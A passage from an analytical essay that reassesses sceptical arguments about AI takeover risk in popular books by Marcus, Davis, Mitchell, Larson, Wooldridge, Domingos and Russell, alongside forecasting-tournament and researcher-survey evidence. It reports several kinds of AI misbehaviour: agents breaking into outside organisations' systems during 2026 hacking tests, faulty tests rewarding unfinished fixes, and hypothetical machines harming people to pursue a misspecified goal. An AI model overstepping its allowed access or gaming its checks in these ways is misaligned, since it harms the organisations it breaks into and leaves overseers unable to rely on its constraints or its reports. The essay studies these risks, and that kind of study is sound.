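4. So nobody needs to worry about it now.

Premise 2, the capability claim, has held up badly. Language models now resolve pronouns that Marcus and Davis thought deep learning couldn't begin to tackle, and GPT-4 reportedly handled everyday situations that GPT-3 had got wrong. It is still unclear whether models can cope with rare, strange situations, so a defender could keep a weaker version of the premise. But suppose the premise is entirely false.

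Without premise 2, the other premises no longer support the conclusion, but it doesn't follow that people should worry now. To show that, someone would have to argue that AI with common sense might act against people's interests, that people might be unable to stop it, and that work done now would help. A model's score on Winograd schemas is not evidence for any of these claims.

Authors usually left premise 3 unstated, although the argument needs it. Suppose that making a dangerous AI safe would take ten years of research, and that a sceptic's best guess is that such an AI is forty years away, with a 10 per cent chance that it will arrive between ten and twenty years from now. Research that starts today would be finished in time, but research that starts in ten years would have a 10 per cent chance of being too late. Believing that dangerous AI is far off therefore justifies waiting only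 if one is fairly sure of it.

AI experts were unsure when general AI would arrive. Literary Hub's *If Planet Death Doesn't Get Us, an AI Superintelligence Most Certainly Will* cites a 2013 survey of hundreds of them by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. The median optimistic prediction was 2022, and the median pessimistic one was 2075. The article compares the risk from AI to climate change, which people can't dismiss just because scientists are unsure how severe it will be.

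Marcus himself has rejected premise 3. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he says that forecasts of AGI in two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test". But he thinks society should work much harder on AI safety, because even 10 to 20 years is not a lot of time.

Russell accepted much of premise 2 in 2019, since his list of missing breakthroughs included language and common sense. He still thought the danger deserved immediate attention, and in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* he argued against colleagues who disagreed. His main claim was that people lose if they give the wrong objective to a machine more intelligent than they are. That claim doesn't depend on when such a machine arrives, so his error about language doesn't weaken his verdict and, if anything, means the danger is closer. The sceptics also thought big discoveries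 were still missing, so they disagreed with him mostly about other premises.

Wooldridge's verdict on risk seems to depend more than any other author's on human-like AI being far off, at least as Curtis reports him. He wanted to correct a public debate full of humanlike robots and machines that take over the world. In Curtis's paraphrase, building a robot that thinks and acts like a person was "fiendishly difficult" and might never be feasible. Only a machine that could understand other people's beliefs and desires would truly pass the Turing test, and that might remain a fantasy for many years.

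By 2023 Larson thought that ChatGPT could pass that test with an unsuspecting questioner. The word "truly" leaves Wooldridge some room, and fooling a stranger in conversation is weak evidence of a humanlike mind. But he now needs evidence other than conversation that AI is far from having one. Wooldridge also warned against placing too much trust in systems that usually make the right decision, such as early autonomous cars, which caused fatal accidents while their human drivers weren't paying attention. This warning doesn't depend on how far AI is from a humanlike mind.

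### Common sense as a safeguard

Larson and Mitchell also argued that common sense would make a machine safe. This reverses premise 1 of the argument from distance, that a machine needs common sense to be dangerous.

*We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (Mitchell, 2019) responded to Russell's example of an AI system that is told to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and concludes that the best way is to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell objected that this machine was supposed to be far better than any person at "general wisdom and social skills" and yet lacked common sense. She argued that human intelligence is a strongly integrated system, in which emotions, desires and a sense of self can't easily be separated from the rest. She thought that general AI, if it ever came, would take "many decades, if not centuries", and that common sense, values and social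 judgement would temper its pursuit of any objective. She added that she couldn't prove this.

Larson made much the same point to FARSIGHT about Bostrom's example of an AI that turns everyone into paperclips because its instructions are to make as many as possible. "Real computer intelligence would realise that it's not intended to wipe us out", he said. He did not rule out an AI becoming malevolent.

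Language models' success at language supports part of this argument. A current chatbot can readily explain why nobody who asks for less carbon dioxide wants to die, so a machine that simply misunderstands the request looks less plausible than it did in 2019. However, a machine that understands what people intend won't necessarily act on it. A burglar knows that the owner wants to keep the lawnmower but takes it anyway. Larson's reply addresses only whether the machine would understand us. Mitchell's also addresses its values, but it depends on her claim that intelligence and values can't be separated.

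Her later essay on jagged intelligence makes that claim harder to defend, since it describes machines that have some abilities without others. Mitchell could answer that a jagged system doesn't have general intelligence, and that only a general intelligence would need the safeguard. But together, the safeguard and the argument from distance imply that a machine is either too weak to be dangerous because it lacks common sense or too sensible because it has it. They don't cover a machine that is capable enough to do serious harm but sensible only most of the time.

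Another of Mitchell's premises has held up better than Russell's version. She wrote that a machine's objectives would not be easily "inserted" or "aligned", and would develop as it became "embedded in human society and culture". This describes LLMs fairly well, since they learn from an enormous amount of human writing and then from people's preferences. Their programs have no line stating a goal that an engineer could get wrong in the way Russell feared. Mitchell meant this as reassurance, but if engineers can't easily insert an objective, they may also find it hard to remove a bad one.

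Mitchell also borrowed an argument from Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "perhaps not". People can't load numbers into their own neurons to total a grocery bill, and a thinking machine might have no better access to its circuits. Mitchell used this argument to question whether a machine could combine humanlike wisdom with a computer's speed and precision. The argument is partly right about LLMs, which can make arithmetic mistakes when they work in text, but an LLM with tools can calculate with a computer's precision.

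None of this settles how far off general AI is, so the claim that it is distant still gives Mitchell's and Larson's verdicts some support, though less than before. Mitchell also kept her verdict in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release. Mind Matters (2022) quotes an article she wrote for Quanta, dated thirteen days after the release, which said that to many outsiders AI alignment, the effort to make AI pursue what people intend, "looks something like a religion". That is too soon to read much into the article, though it would be surprising if fluent conversation had been her main test of the danger.

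### Machines with no will of their own

Domingos set out his argument most fully in 2018, in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them*. He wrote that machines were unlikely to enslave or exterminate anyone because they have no will of their own, and that AI was no more likely to turn on people than "your hand is to slap you". People set the goals, such as finding the shortest route from a hotel to an airport, and the goals don't change as the machine gets better at the task. The machine automatically discards solutions that make no progress. People can check the results and verify that the machine obeys constraints such as the rules of the road.

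None of those premises mentions language or common sense. In the same essay Domingos wrote that deep learning was not good for acquiring commonsense knowledge or for reasoning, but his argument doesn't depend on that claim. He also wrote that AIs able to do everything people can were "still very distant", but he used this to argue against the fear of mass unemployment. Only the 2015 account of his views links the fear of a takeover to how far off general AI is, and it adds that such an AI would need safeguards.

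Another article from the period, Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, argues more generally that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because intelligence was key to social dominance among our often violent primate ancestors. If that is right, greater intelligence does not make a machine more inclined to take over, and the failed forecasts about language do not affect the argument.

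The standard objection is that a machine can do harm without any wish to dominate. Russell's climate system, for example, removes people as a means to an end. So the disagreement is about whether a machine that competently pursues an ordinary goal might take harmful steps that nobody asked for. Domingos conceded a mild version of this in his essay. He warned that AIs tend to give people what they asked for instead of what they wanted, and advised readers to think twice before telling a self-driving car to reach the airport on time at all costs. He was confident because he expected people to remain able to check.

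LLMs also somewhat weaken his other premises. Engineers do choose what training rewards, as he said, but they don't write a goal such as "be helpful" into the finished network, so they have to test afterwards how the model behaves in new situations. Automatic checks can also be wrong. If a SWE-Bench Pro task accepts an incomplete fix, training on it would reward the model for work it hadn't finished.

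Domingos asked, in Financial Sense's *One Algorithm to Rule Them All*, why anyone would create agents with goals separate from ours. Companies have since built agents because customers want software that can finish a long task without asking permission at every step. They intend those agents to share the customer's goal, so his question is still a good objection to the idea that someone would design a machine to be a rival. It is a weaker objection to the idea that an agent could pick up unwanted behavior during training.

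In the summer of 2026, OpenAI (in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*) and Anthropic each reported that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests of hacking ability. In Anthropic's case, people had misconfigured the tests. These break-ins are evidence against the premise that engineers can rely on the constraints they put on AI. They are much weaker evidence that AI has a will of its own, since an agent told to break into something can go too far without wanting anything for itself.

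Davis shared Domingos's conclusion, though he disliked much of the book. In his review for SIAM News, he agreed that there was "no danger" of computers developing their own goals, as Skynet does in the *Terminator* films, and exterminating or enslaving people. A year earlier, in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) had disputed Bostrom's view that it would be especially difficult to make a superintelligence behave ethically. That argument did not depend on the shortcomings of deep learning. LLMs partly bear him out, because instruction training gives them a workable grasp of ordinary moral expectations, but the 2026 break-ins show that a model can grasp a rule and still break it.

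Domingos was equally confident about weapons. According to a review of *The Master Algorithm*, he believed combat robots could learn basic ethical rules. The reviewer objected that a robot can only follow the ethics its programmer gives it, a worry about the programmer that better AI does not remove.

### Trusting weak machines

Domingos wrote in his book that people worry "that computers will get too smart and take over the world", but that the real problem is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world." Grunberg's *Smart* notes that Mitchell quoted this line in the *New York Times*, where she argued that the most dangerous thing about AI was that people would trust it too much and give it too much autonomy without fully knowing its limits. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature* lists related worries from Mitchell's book,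 including unethical uses of data and systems that hackers can easily fool.

Marcus and Davis relied on this ground most heavily. Turck's *AI's Trust Problem* quotes their comparison of worrying about an AI takeover to worrying about traffic accidents in the fourteenth century, when good hygiene would have helped people much more. *Rebooting AI*, a summary on the book-summary site PrometheusRoot, quotes a sentence from near the end of their book, where they say their biggest fear is that "our aspirations for AI will exceed our grasp."

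The traffic comparison depends on distance in time as well as on priorities. In the fourteenth century, heavy motor traffic was some five hundred years away, and nobody could have done anything useful about it. The comparison loses its force if the gap is a few decades, as Marcus's later remark about 10 to 20 years implies. Robots' trouble with doorknobs was also a poor sign of how distant the risk was. PrometheusRoot points out that Atlas, a Boston Dynamics robot, could open doors before the book went to print, and an agent that does its damage over a network doesn't need hands.

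Unreliable AI is a real danger, however far off much more advanced AI may be. In Big Think, Marcus called existing systems "basically a glorified calculator" and said it was risky, and probably foolish, to let them decide who goes to jail or gets a job. The calculator comparison no longer fits, but the warning doesn't depend on it, because a system can be far better than a calculator and still invent a patient's symptoms in a medical note.

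Better abilities can make this danger worse, because people use a capable system more. If an assistant gets one answer in five wrong and handles 1,000 questions a day, it makes 200 errors a day. If its successor gets one in fifty wrong but handles a million questions a day, it makes 20,000. If people also check the better system less often, they catch fewer of those errors. In 2025, European journalists found fault with the news answers of AI assistants that were much more fluent than any system the books described.

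This ground also depends on a claim about capability, that AI isn't reliable enough to deserve the trust people place in it, and the record has so far supported that claim. Marcus made the dependence explicit in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, in the year GPT-4 came out. He wrote that his immediate worry was not superintelligent machines beyond human control but "Mediocre AI", which is unreliable, widely deployed and has access to the world through other software.

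The dangers of unreliable AI today are a weaker reason not to worry about a takeover than they may seem, because a takeover could still be a danger later. To conclude from "weak AI is dangerous" that "powerful AI is not worth worrying about", an author needs a further premise, such as that powerful AI is far off or that attention to one danger takes attention away from the other. Larson used the second premise when he complained, according to Horgan, that science-fiction scenarios distract people from "very real dangers".

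Larson feared that false speeches and videos would disrupt elections, and that armies would hand decisions to weapons such as submarines that can continue a mission after losing contact with people. If countries automate warfare too far, he said, they will be "placing humanity's future into the hands of these systems". He therefore allowed that AI could cause a catastrophe through human decisions, without any superintelligence. Broad reports Larson's earlier argument that overconfidence in machines lowers people's opinion of their own intelligence. A better chatbot is unlikely to cure that harm either.

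Marcus made a similar distinction in public. According to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he signed the March 2023 letter calling for a global pause in AI development, but not the statement two months later that named extinction as a risk. Jammot (2023) reports in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* that he didn't sign the statement because the scenarios were "not that concrete", adding "at least for now". A detailed account of how a catastrophe might unfold could have answered that objection, but better language skills in AI systems wouldn't have.

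Penguin Random House's description of *Rebooting AI* suggests that people won't need to worry about "machine overlords" if they are wise along the way. It urges developers to focus on common sense and deep understanding instead of statistical analysis and ever larger collections of data. Companies went on to collect far more data. A reader who accepted the book's account of how to make AI trustworthy should therefore feel less reassured than in 2019, unless the additional data produced that understanding.

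### Do current systems still lack what danger requires?

A sceptic can give up the failed premises and still say that today's systems lack whatever would make them dangerous. One version of this argument concerns motives. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that most stories about AI domination confuse two different things that people call "goals". He says evolution gave animals drives that hold in every context and come with a deep impulse towards self-preservation, whereas digital systems have narrow targets that depend on the context and involve no sense of self.

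His distinction has testable implications. If an agent's goals are narrow and depend on context, it should stop when a clear instruction blocks its way, and it shouldn't protect itself from being switched off when the task gives it no reason to. Researchers could give the same agent many tasks, forbid an easy shortcut in each, and count how often it takes the shortcut anyway. Rewording the ban would show whether the agent had misread it. Violations that were common, followed the agent's task across settings and continued after training against them would count against Boudry. If they disappeared once the instructions were clear, that would support him.

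The incidents of 2026 can't replace such a count because, like Marcus's lists of wrong answers, they show that something happens but not how often. Even a record with no violations has to be long to be reassuring. If an agent breaks no rules in 1,000 independent runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent ($3/1000$), at 95 per cent confidence. At a million runs a day, that would allow up to about 3,000 violations daily.

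Even if the evidence on motives favoured Boudry, it would not rule out the danger from literal-minded machines. An agent with a narrow target and no sense of self could still cause great harm if its target was wrong and it was capable enough. Boudry's argument is much stronger against the selfish, aggressive machine of the films than against Russell's climate system.

Another version of the reply is that if ChatGPT's failures are as unpredictable as Larson complained, a system this erratic might never carry out a long and harmful plan. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will get all 100 steps of a plan right only about 37 per cent of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). But if the agent can start again without anyone noticing, ten independent attempts give it about a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Unreliability therefore protects people only if someone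 notices the failures and responds to them.

Evidence on this version would include the length of tasks agents can finish without help, how often they recover from their mistakes, and how often human monitors catch those mistakes. METR's time horizons partly measure the first, mostly for software, and have been rising fast. They provide little evidence about monitoring, which may matter more, since a capable agent under close watch could be safer than an error-prone one that nobody monitors.

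| Author | Grounds for the verdict | Grounds lost or weakened | Grounds remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larson | Superintelligence is decades away, if possible at all; a truly intelligent machine would know what people intend; misinformation and autonomous weapons are the real dangers | Distance weakened, since language hurdles fell sooner than he expected | Understanding of intentions, though it doesn't guarantee good behaviour; misuse and weapons |
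| Marcus and Davis | Robots are too limited for a takeover; Davis also saw no danger of computers forming their own goals and thought ethical behaviour feasible; people will trust unreliable AI | Distance weakened, and Marcus no longer treats it as a reason to wait; ethical control weakened by the 2026 incidents | No goals of their own, still in dispute; unreliable AI, which wider use has made more serious |
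| Mitchell | General AI is many decades off; common sense and values would temper it; too much trust is the most dangerous thing | Distance weakened; the idea that abilities and values come as a package weakened by jagged systems | Too much trust and misuse |
| Wooldridge (as Curtis reports) | Humanlike machines are extremely difficult and perhaps impossible; people trust systems that lack understanding | Distance weakened, since conversation is no longer a good sign of it | Too much trust |
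| Domingos | Machines have no will; people set goals and check results; general AI is far off; misuse is the central worry | Distance weakened; checking weakened by the 2026 incidents and by faulty tests | No will, still in dispute; misuse |
| Russell (who took the danger seriously) | A more intelligent machine with the wrong objective would defeat people | None, since the argument has no date; his picture of an inserted objective fits LLMs poorly | The argument that a capable machine can do harm without wanting power |

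## What an author's errors on capability say about their judgement of risk

Domingos dismissed a machine takeover mainly because he thought machines have no will of their own, and chatbots' success with pronouns or contracts doesn't refute that. But few readers of a popular book can check an argument about machines' motives, so they rely partly on the author's judgement, and an author who misjudged what AI could do might also have misjudged the danger. How much less readers should trust such an author depends on how often people with good judgement made the same mistakes, and on whether people who judge AI's abilities well also judge its dangers well.

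### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reader thinks an author is 70 per cent likely to be a sound judge of AI, and then learns that three of the author's claims about capability have failed. Sound judges make three such errors with probability 0.1, and poor judges with probability 0.5. Out of 100 authors like this one, 70 are sound judges, and 7 of them make the errors. The other 30 are poor judges, and 15 of them make the errors. That leaves 22 authors with three errors each, only 7 of them sound, so the reader's 70 per cent should fall to about 32:

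$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{errors}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.07}{0.22} \approx 0.32$$

The errors lower the chance that the author is a sound judge from 0.7 to 0.32, but they reduce trust in the risk verdict by less. If sound judges are right about risk 90 per cent of the time and poor ones 50 per cent, the verdict's chance of being right falls from $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.78$ to $0.32 \times 0.9 + 0.68 \times 0.5 \approx 0.63$. Even a hundred failed claims could not push it below 50 per cent, because on these assumptions poor judges are still right half the time.

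It may be unfair to count the errors as three separate failures. Someone who did not foresee in 2019 how much a network could learn from predicting text would have been wrong about pronouns, background knowledge and imaginary changes to a story for the same reason. A sound judge is therefore more likely to make all three errors than if they were independent. If the probability of making all three is 0.4 for a sound judge and 0.7 for a poor one, the chance that the author is sound falls only to 57 per cent, and trust in the verdict falls only to 73 per cent.

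Both calculations assume that people who judge capability well also judge risk better. If good and bad judges of capability are equally likely to be right about risk, an author's errors on capability are no reason to trust their judgement of risk any less.

| Invented assumption | Chance that the author is a sound judge, after the errors | Trust in the risk verdict, before and after |
|---|---|---|
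| Three separate errors | 32% | 78%, then 63% |
| Three errors with one cause | 57% | 78%, then 73% |
| Separate errors, but skill does not carry over to risk | 32% | 78%, then 78% |
| Separate errors, and poor judges are right about risk only 30% of the time | 32% | 72%, then 49% |

### What the forecasting tournament found

The best evidence on which assumption is realistic comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for it. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other sources of danger. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

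*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes the procedure. Experts and superforecasters first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others of their own type. The organisers then merged groups of experts with groups of superforecasters, and finally showed everyone the other groups' forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their answers at each stage and typically spent dozens of hours on the task. They could win prizes for accuracy on nearer-term questions and, on some questions, for predicting other participants' answers.

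The discussions changed few minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

Three years later, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Four were about AI results that the books' authors would have recognised as hard: competition mathematics (the MATH benchmark), exam questions up to postgraduate level (MMLU), questions about long passages (QuALITY), and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

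| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups made these forecasts two years after GPT-3 came out, so they knew more about language models than nearly all of the ten authors did when they wrote. They still thought the actual outcomes were unlikely. Underestimating language models was therefore common among people with good forecasting records, so 0.1 looks much too low as the chance that a sound judge would have made the books' errors. The example with a shared cause is probably closer to the truth.

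The four scores in the table rose largely because the same general-purpose models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. The ratio of the averages, about 2.5 to 1, is a better guide to how much more the experts had foreseen.

By contrast, both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. Someone who generally expects technology to advance quickly would have seemed a good judge of AI but a poor judge of hydrogen, so apparently good or bad judgement of AI may partly reflect a general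 expectation about how fast technology advances.

The institute then compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accurate forecasters were no more likely than inaccurate ones to think that AI, or anything else, would cause a catastrophe.

If skill at short-run forecasting carried over to judging long-run danger, the better forecasters' risk estimates should have been closer to the truth, and so should usually have differed from everyone else's. The estimates did not differ, which is some evidence that a good record on short-run questions is a poor guide to a person's judgement of long-run danger. It is not proof, because nobody yet knows which risk estimates are right.

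It is weak evidence, though. The 38 questions ranged from carbon capture to nuclear weapons, so the scores measured much more than judgement of AI. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. A score that hardly separates skilled people from a formula probably reveals little about their other judgements. The participants most and least worried about AI had also largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage from the full study that a reader quoted under the 2023 announcement. Where the two groups expect the same things by 2030, the results can't show which is right about 2100.

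### People who knew what others thought

The tournament's other test of skill, predicting other people's forecasts, did correlate with risk estimates. The participants who did best on it gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Researchers are interested in this ability because they can score it immediately, whereas a forecast about 2100 will take decades to check.

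People tend to assume that others think as they do, which is a simpler explanation for the finding than that authors who played down the danger were better judges of it. Suppose the typical participant puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent. Someone whose own estimate is 1 per cent, and who guesses that others agree, will be nearly right about the typical estimate, while someone who does the same with an estimate of 30 per cent will be far off. The first person scores better without knowing anything more about extinction.

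Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most convinced of the danger from AI overestimated how much danger other people saw. These participants also made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when embarrassing feedback is a distant prospect. This is a fair criticism of the worried participants, but it also applies to confident sceptics, who won't be corrected before 2100 either.

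A reader of the 2023 announcement offered a counterexample. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, and the combined forecast on the website Metaculus had both done very well in a forecasting contest two years running, and they rated AI catastrophe as more likely than the average superforecaster did. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that he might have noticed the example because he agreed with it.

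### Do AI researchers do better?

Most of the authors had worked on AI for years, which gave them a different claim to trust from a superforecaster's. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers with recent papers at leading venues, who estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their pooled estimate was a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Similar surveys had given 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. The date therefore moved one year earlier in the six years that included GPT-3, and thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months that included ChatGPT. The field as a whole was slow to change its mind, which again suggests that the authors' mistakes were ordinary.

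The answers depended heavily on the wording. Researchers who named the year by which they expected a 50 per cent chance gave a date 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. Asking about automating all occupations instead of all tasks moved the date from 2047 to 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues take such differences as a sign that AI experts are not accurate forecasters, but argue that they are still among the people best placed to make an educated guess.

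An earlier paper in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), questioned whether AI experts could foresee progress. It noted that experts on politics had predicted less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation, but suggested that AI might be easier to predict because progress in fields such as computer hardware had been regular. The institute's result is similar to the finding on politics, since individual forecasters in 2022 could not beat a formula that extended the trend.

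Technical skill may carry over even less well to judging risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many highly skilled machine learning experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and those who knew least about these ideas were the least concerned. Their unfamiliarity may explain their lack of concern, but it is equally possible that people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its safety, in which case the survey shows who is interested in the subject, not who is right. Either way, an author who has spent years building learning systems may not have considered the arguments about losing control of them.

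Superforecasters' skill is also limited by how far ahead they are predicting. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. That is an impressive advantage, but the books' risk verdicts cover decades.

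AI programs that make forecasts offer a loose analogy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, about a year before such programs matched the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, the institute found that they did significantly worse on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. People may not share this weakness, but a verdict on risk is mostly a conditional forecast about what would happen if machines became more capable than people, and few of the authors had any record on such questions.

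### Authors and forecasters who feared AI

In 2019 Russell thought that language and common sense needed conceptual breakthroughs. Before his book went on sale, a program built on BERT had passed the school science exam he gave as an example. If a failed claim about language lowers a reader's trust in sceptics such as Mitchell or Wooldridge, Russell's should lower trust in him by a similar amount. His argument about machines with the wrong objective doesn't rest on that forecast, but a reader who accepted the argument mainly on his authority has a little less reason to.

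In the first edition of their textbook (1995), Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner et al., 2020) calls this an exception among AI forecasts, most of which have not been very effective. It suggests that the forecast worked because chess has a widely accepted measure of performance, whereas forecasts of general machine intelligence have none. The different results of Russell's two forecasts therefore reflect the difference between predicting chess ratings and predicting conceptual breakthroughs as much as they reflect his judgement.

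Other people who took the danger seriously made the opposite mistake and expected progress too soon. The clearest case is Lifland and Kokotajlo's *AI 2027*. They measured progress in 2025 at 65 per cent of the pace they had forecast. At that rate, something they expected in two years would take about three.

This error should count against them, and anyone who uses their timelines should lengthen them. It is probably a smaller error than saying deep learning can't reach an ability that a deep-learning system has already begun to show. But the two errors can't be compared exactly, because most of the books gave no dates or numbers.

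Larger disagreements about the speed of AI progress are still open. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Either the panel or the company leaders will turn out to have been badly wrong about speed. The calculation used for the ten books will then apply to the side that was wrong, including the allowance for a shared cause, because most of that side will have made the same mistake for the same reason.

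### Objections

One partly valid defence of the books is that they aren't forecasts. They explained a subject to general readers, often in lively language, and weren't written to be checked sentence by sentence. There is some evidence for this defence, since people who did make forecasts also underestimated progress. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, reviewed forecasts of AI benchmarks that he had commissioned in 2021. The forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7 per cent on MATH by June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3 per cent. At the time, he thought AI experts had done even worse than the forecasters.

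A year later he reversed that view, because experts who made formal predictions did better than the superforecasters. He had based his earlier impression on hallway conversations, and he suspected that effort and small cash incentives explained part of the difference. A sentence in a popular book falls somewhere between a hallway remark and a formal forecast, so it is a noisy sign of how well its author can judge AI. That is a reason to use probabilities that are closer together, such as 0.4 and 0.7 instead of 0.1 and 0.5.

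However, the judgements of risk appeared in the same books, in the same lively language. An author who excuses a sentence on deep learning as popular writing can't expect readers to treat a sentence on machine takeover two chapters later as a considered forecast.

Ten books are a small sample, and anyone choosing claims to grade in 2026 knows how things turned out. The rule for including books helps a little, since it did not depend on how dangerous their authors thought AI was. Only Russell among the ten made loss of control a central warning. Even if forecast quality had nothing to do with views on risk, there would be a one in ten chance that he had the best record, so his record alone can't support a comparison between worried and unworried authors.

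For this question the tournament is much better evidence than the books, because its organisers wrote down the questions and collected the answers before anyone knew the results. It had selection problems too. About 42 per cent of the experts, but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI. A commenter also reported that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, against 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Because of these differences, it is unsafe to attribute the gap between the groups' risk estimates to a difference in knowledge. The differences matter less for the institute's finding that accuracy and risk estimates were not linked, because it looked for that link across individual participants.

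The strongest objection is that an author can be wrong about how fast AI would improve and still be right about whether it is dangerous. AI researchers seem to treat the two questions separately. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their forecast date for machines that outperform people at everything moved thirteen years closer, but their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power stayed at 5 per cent. On a version of the question about people losing control of AI, the median stayed at 10 per cent. The two surveys had different respondents, so these figures can't show whether any one researcher's view changed.

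The speed of AI progress matters directly for authors who thought the danger could be ignored because it was distant. Other authors' errors on capability are most likely to carry over to risk through a habit of overconfidence, and their wording gives some evidence of whether they had it. Wooldridge put "I think" in front of his claim that larger networks would not be enough, and Mitchell admitted that she couldn't prove that common sense would restrain a machine. Marcus and Davis wrote that deep learning "can't even begin" to resolve certain pronouns when it had already begun to do so, and Davis had earlier agreed that there was "no danger" of computers developing goals of their own. The error about pronouns is a reason to treat the equally unhedged claim about goals as less certain than it sounds, though that claim could still be true.
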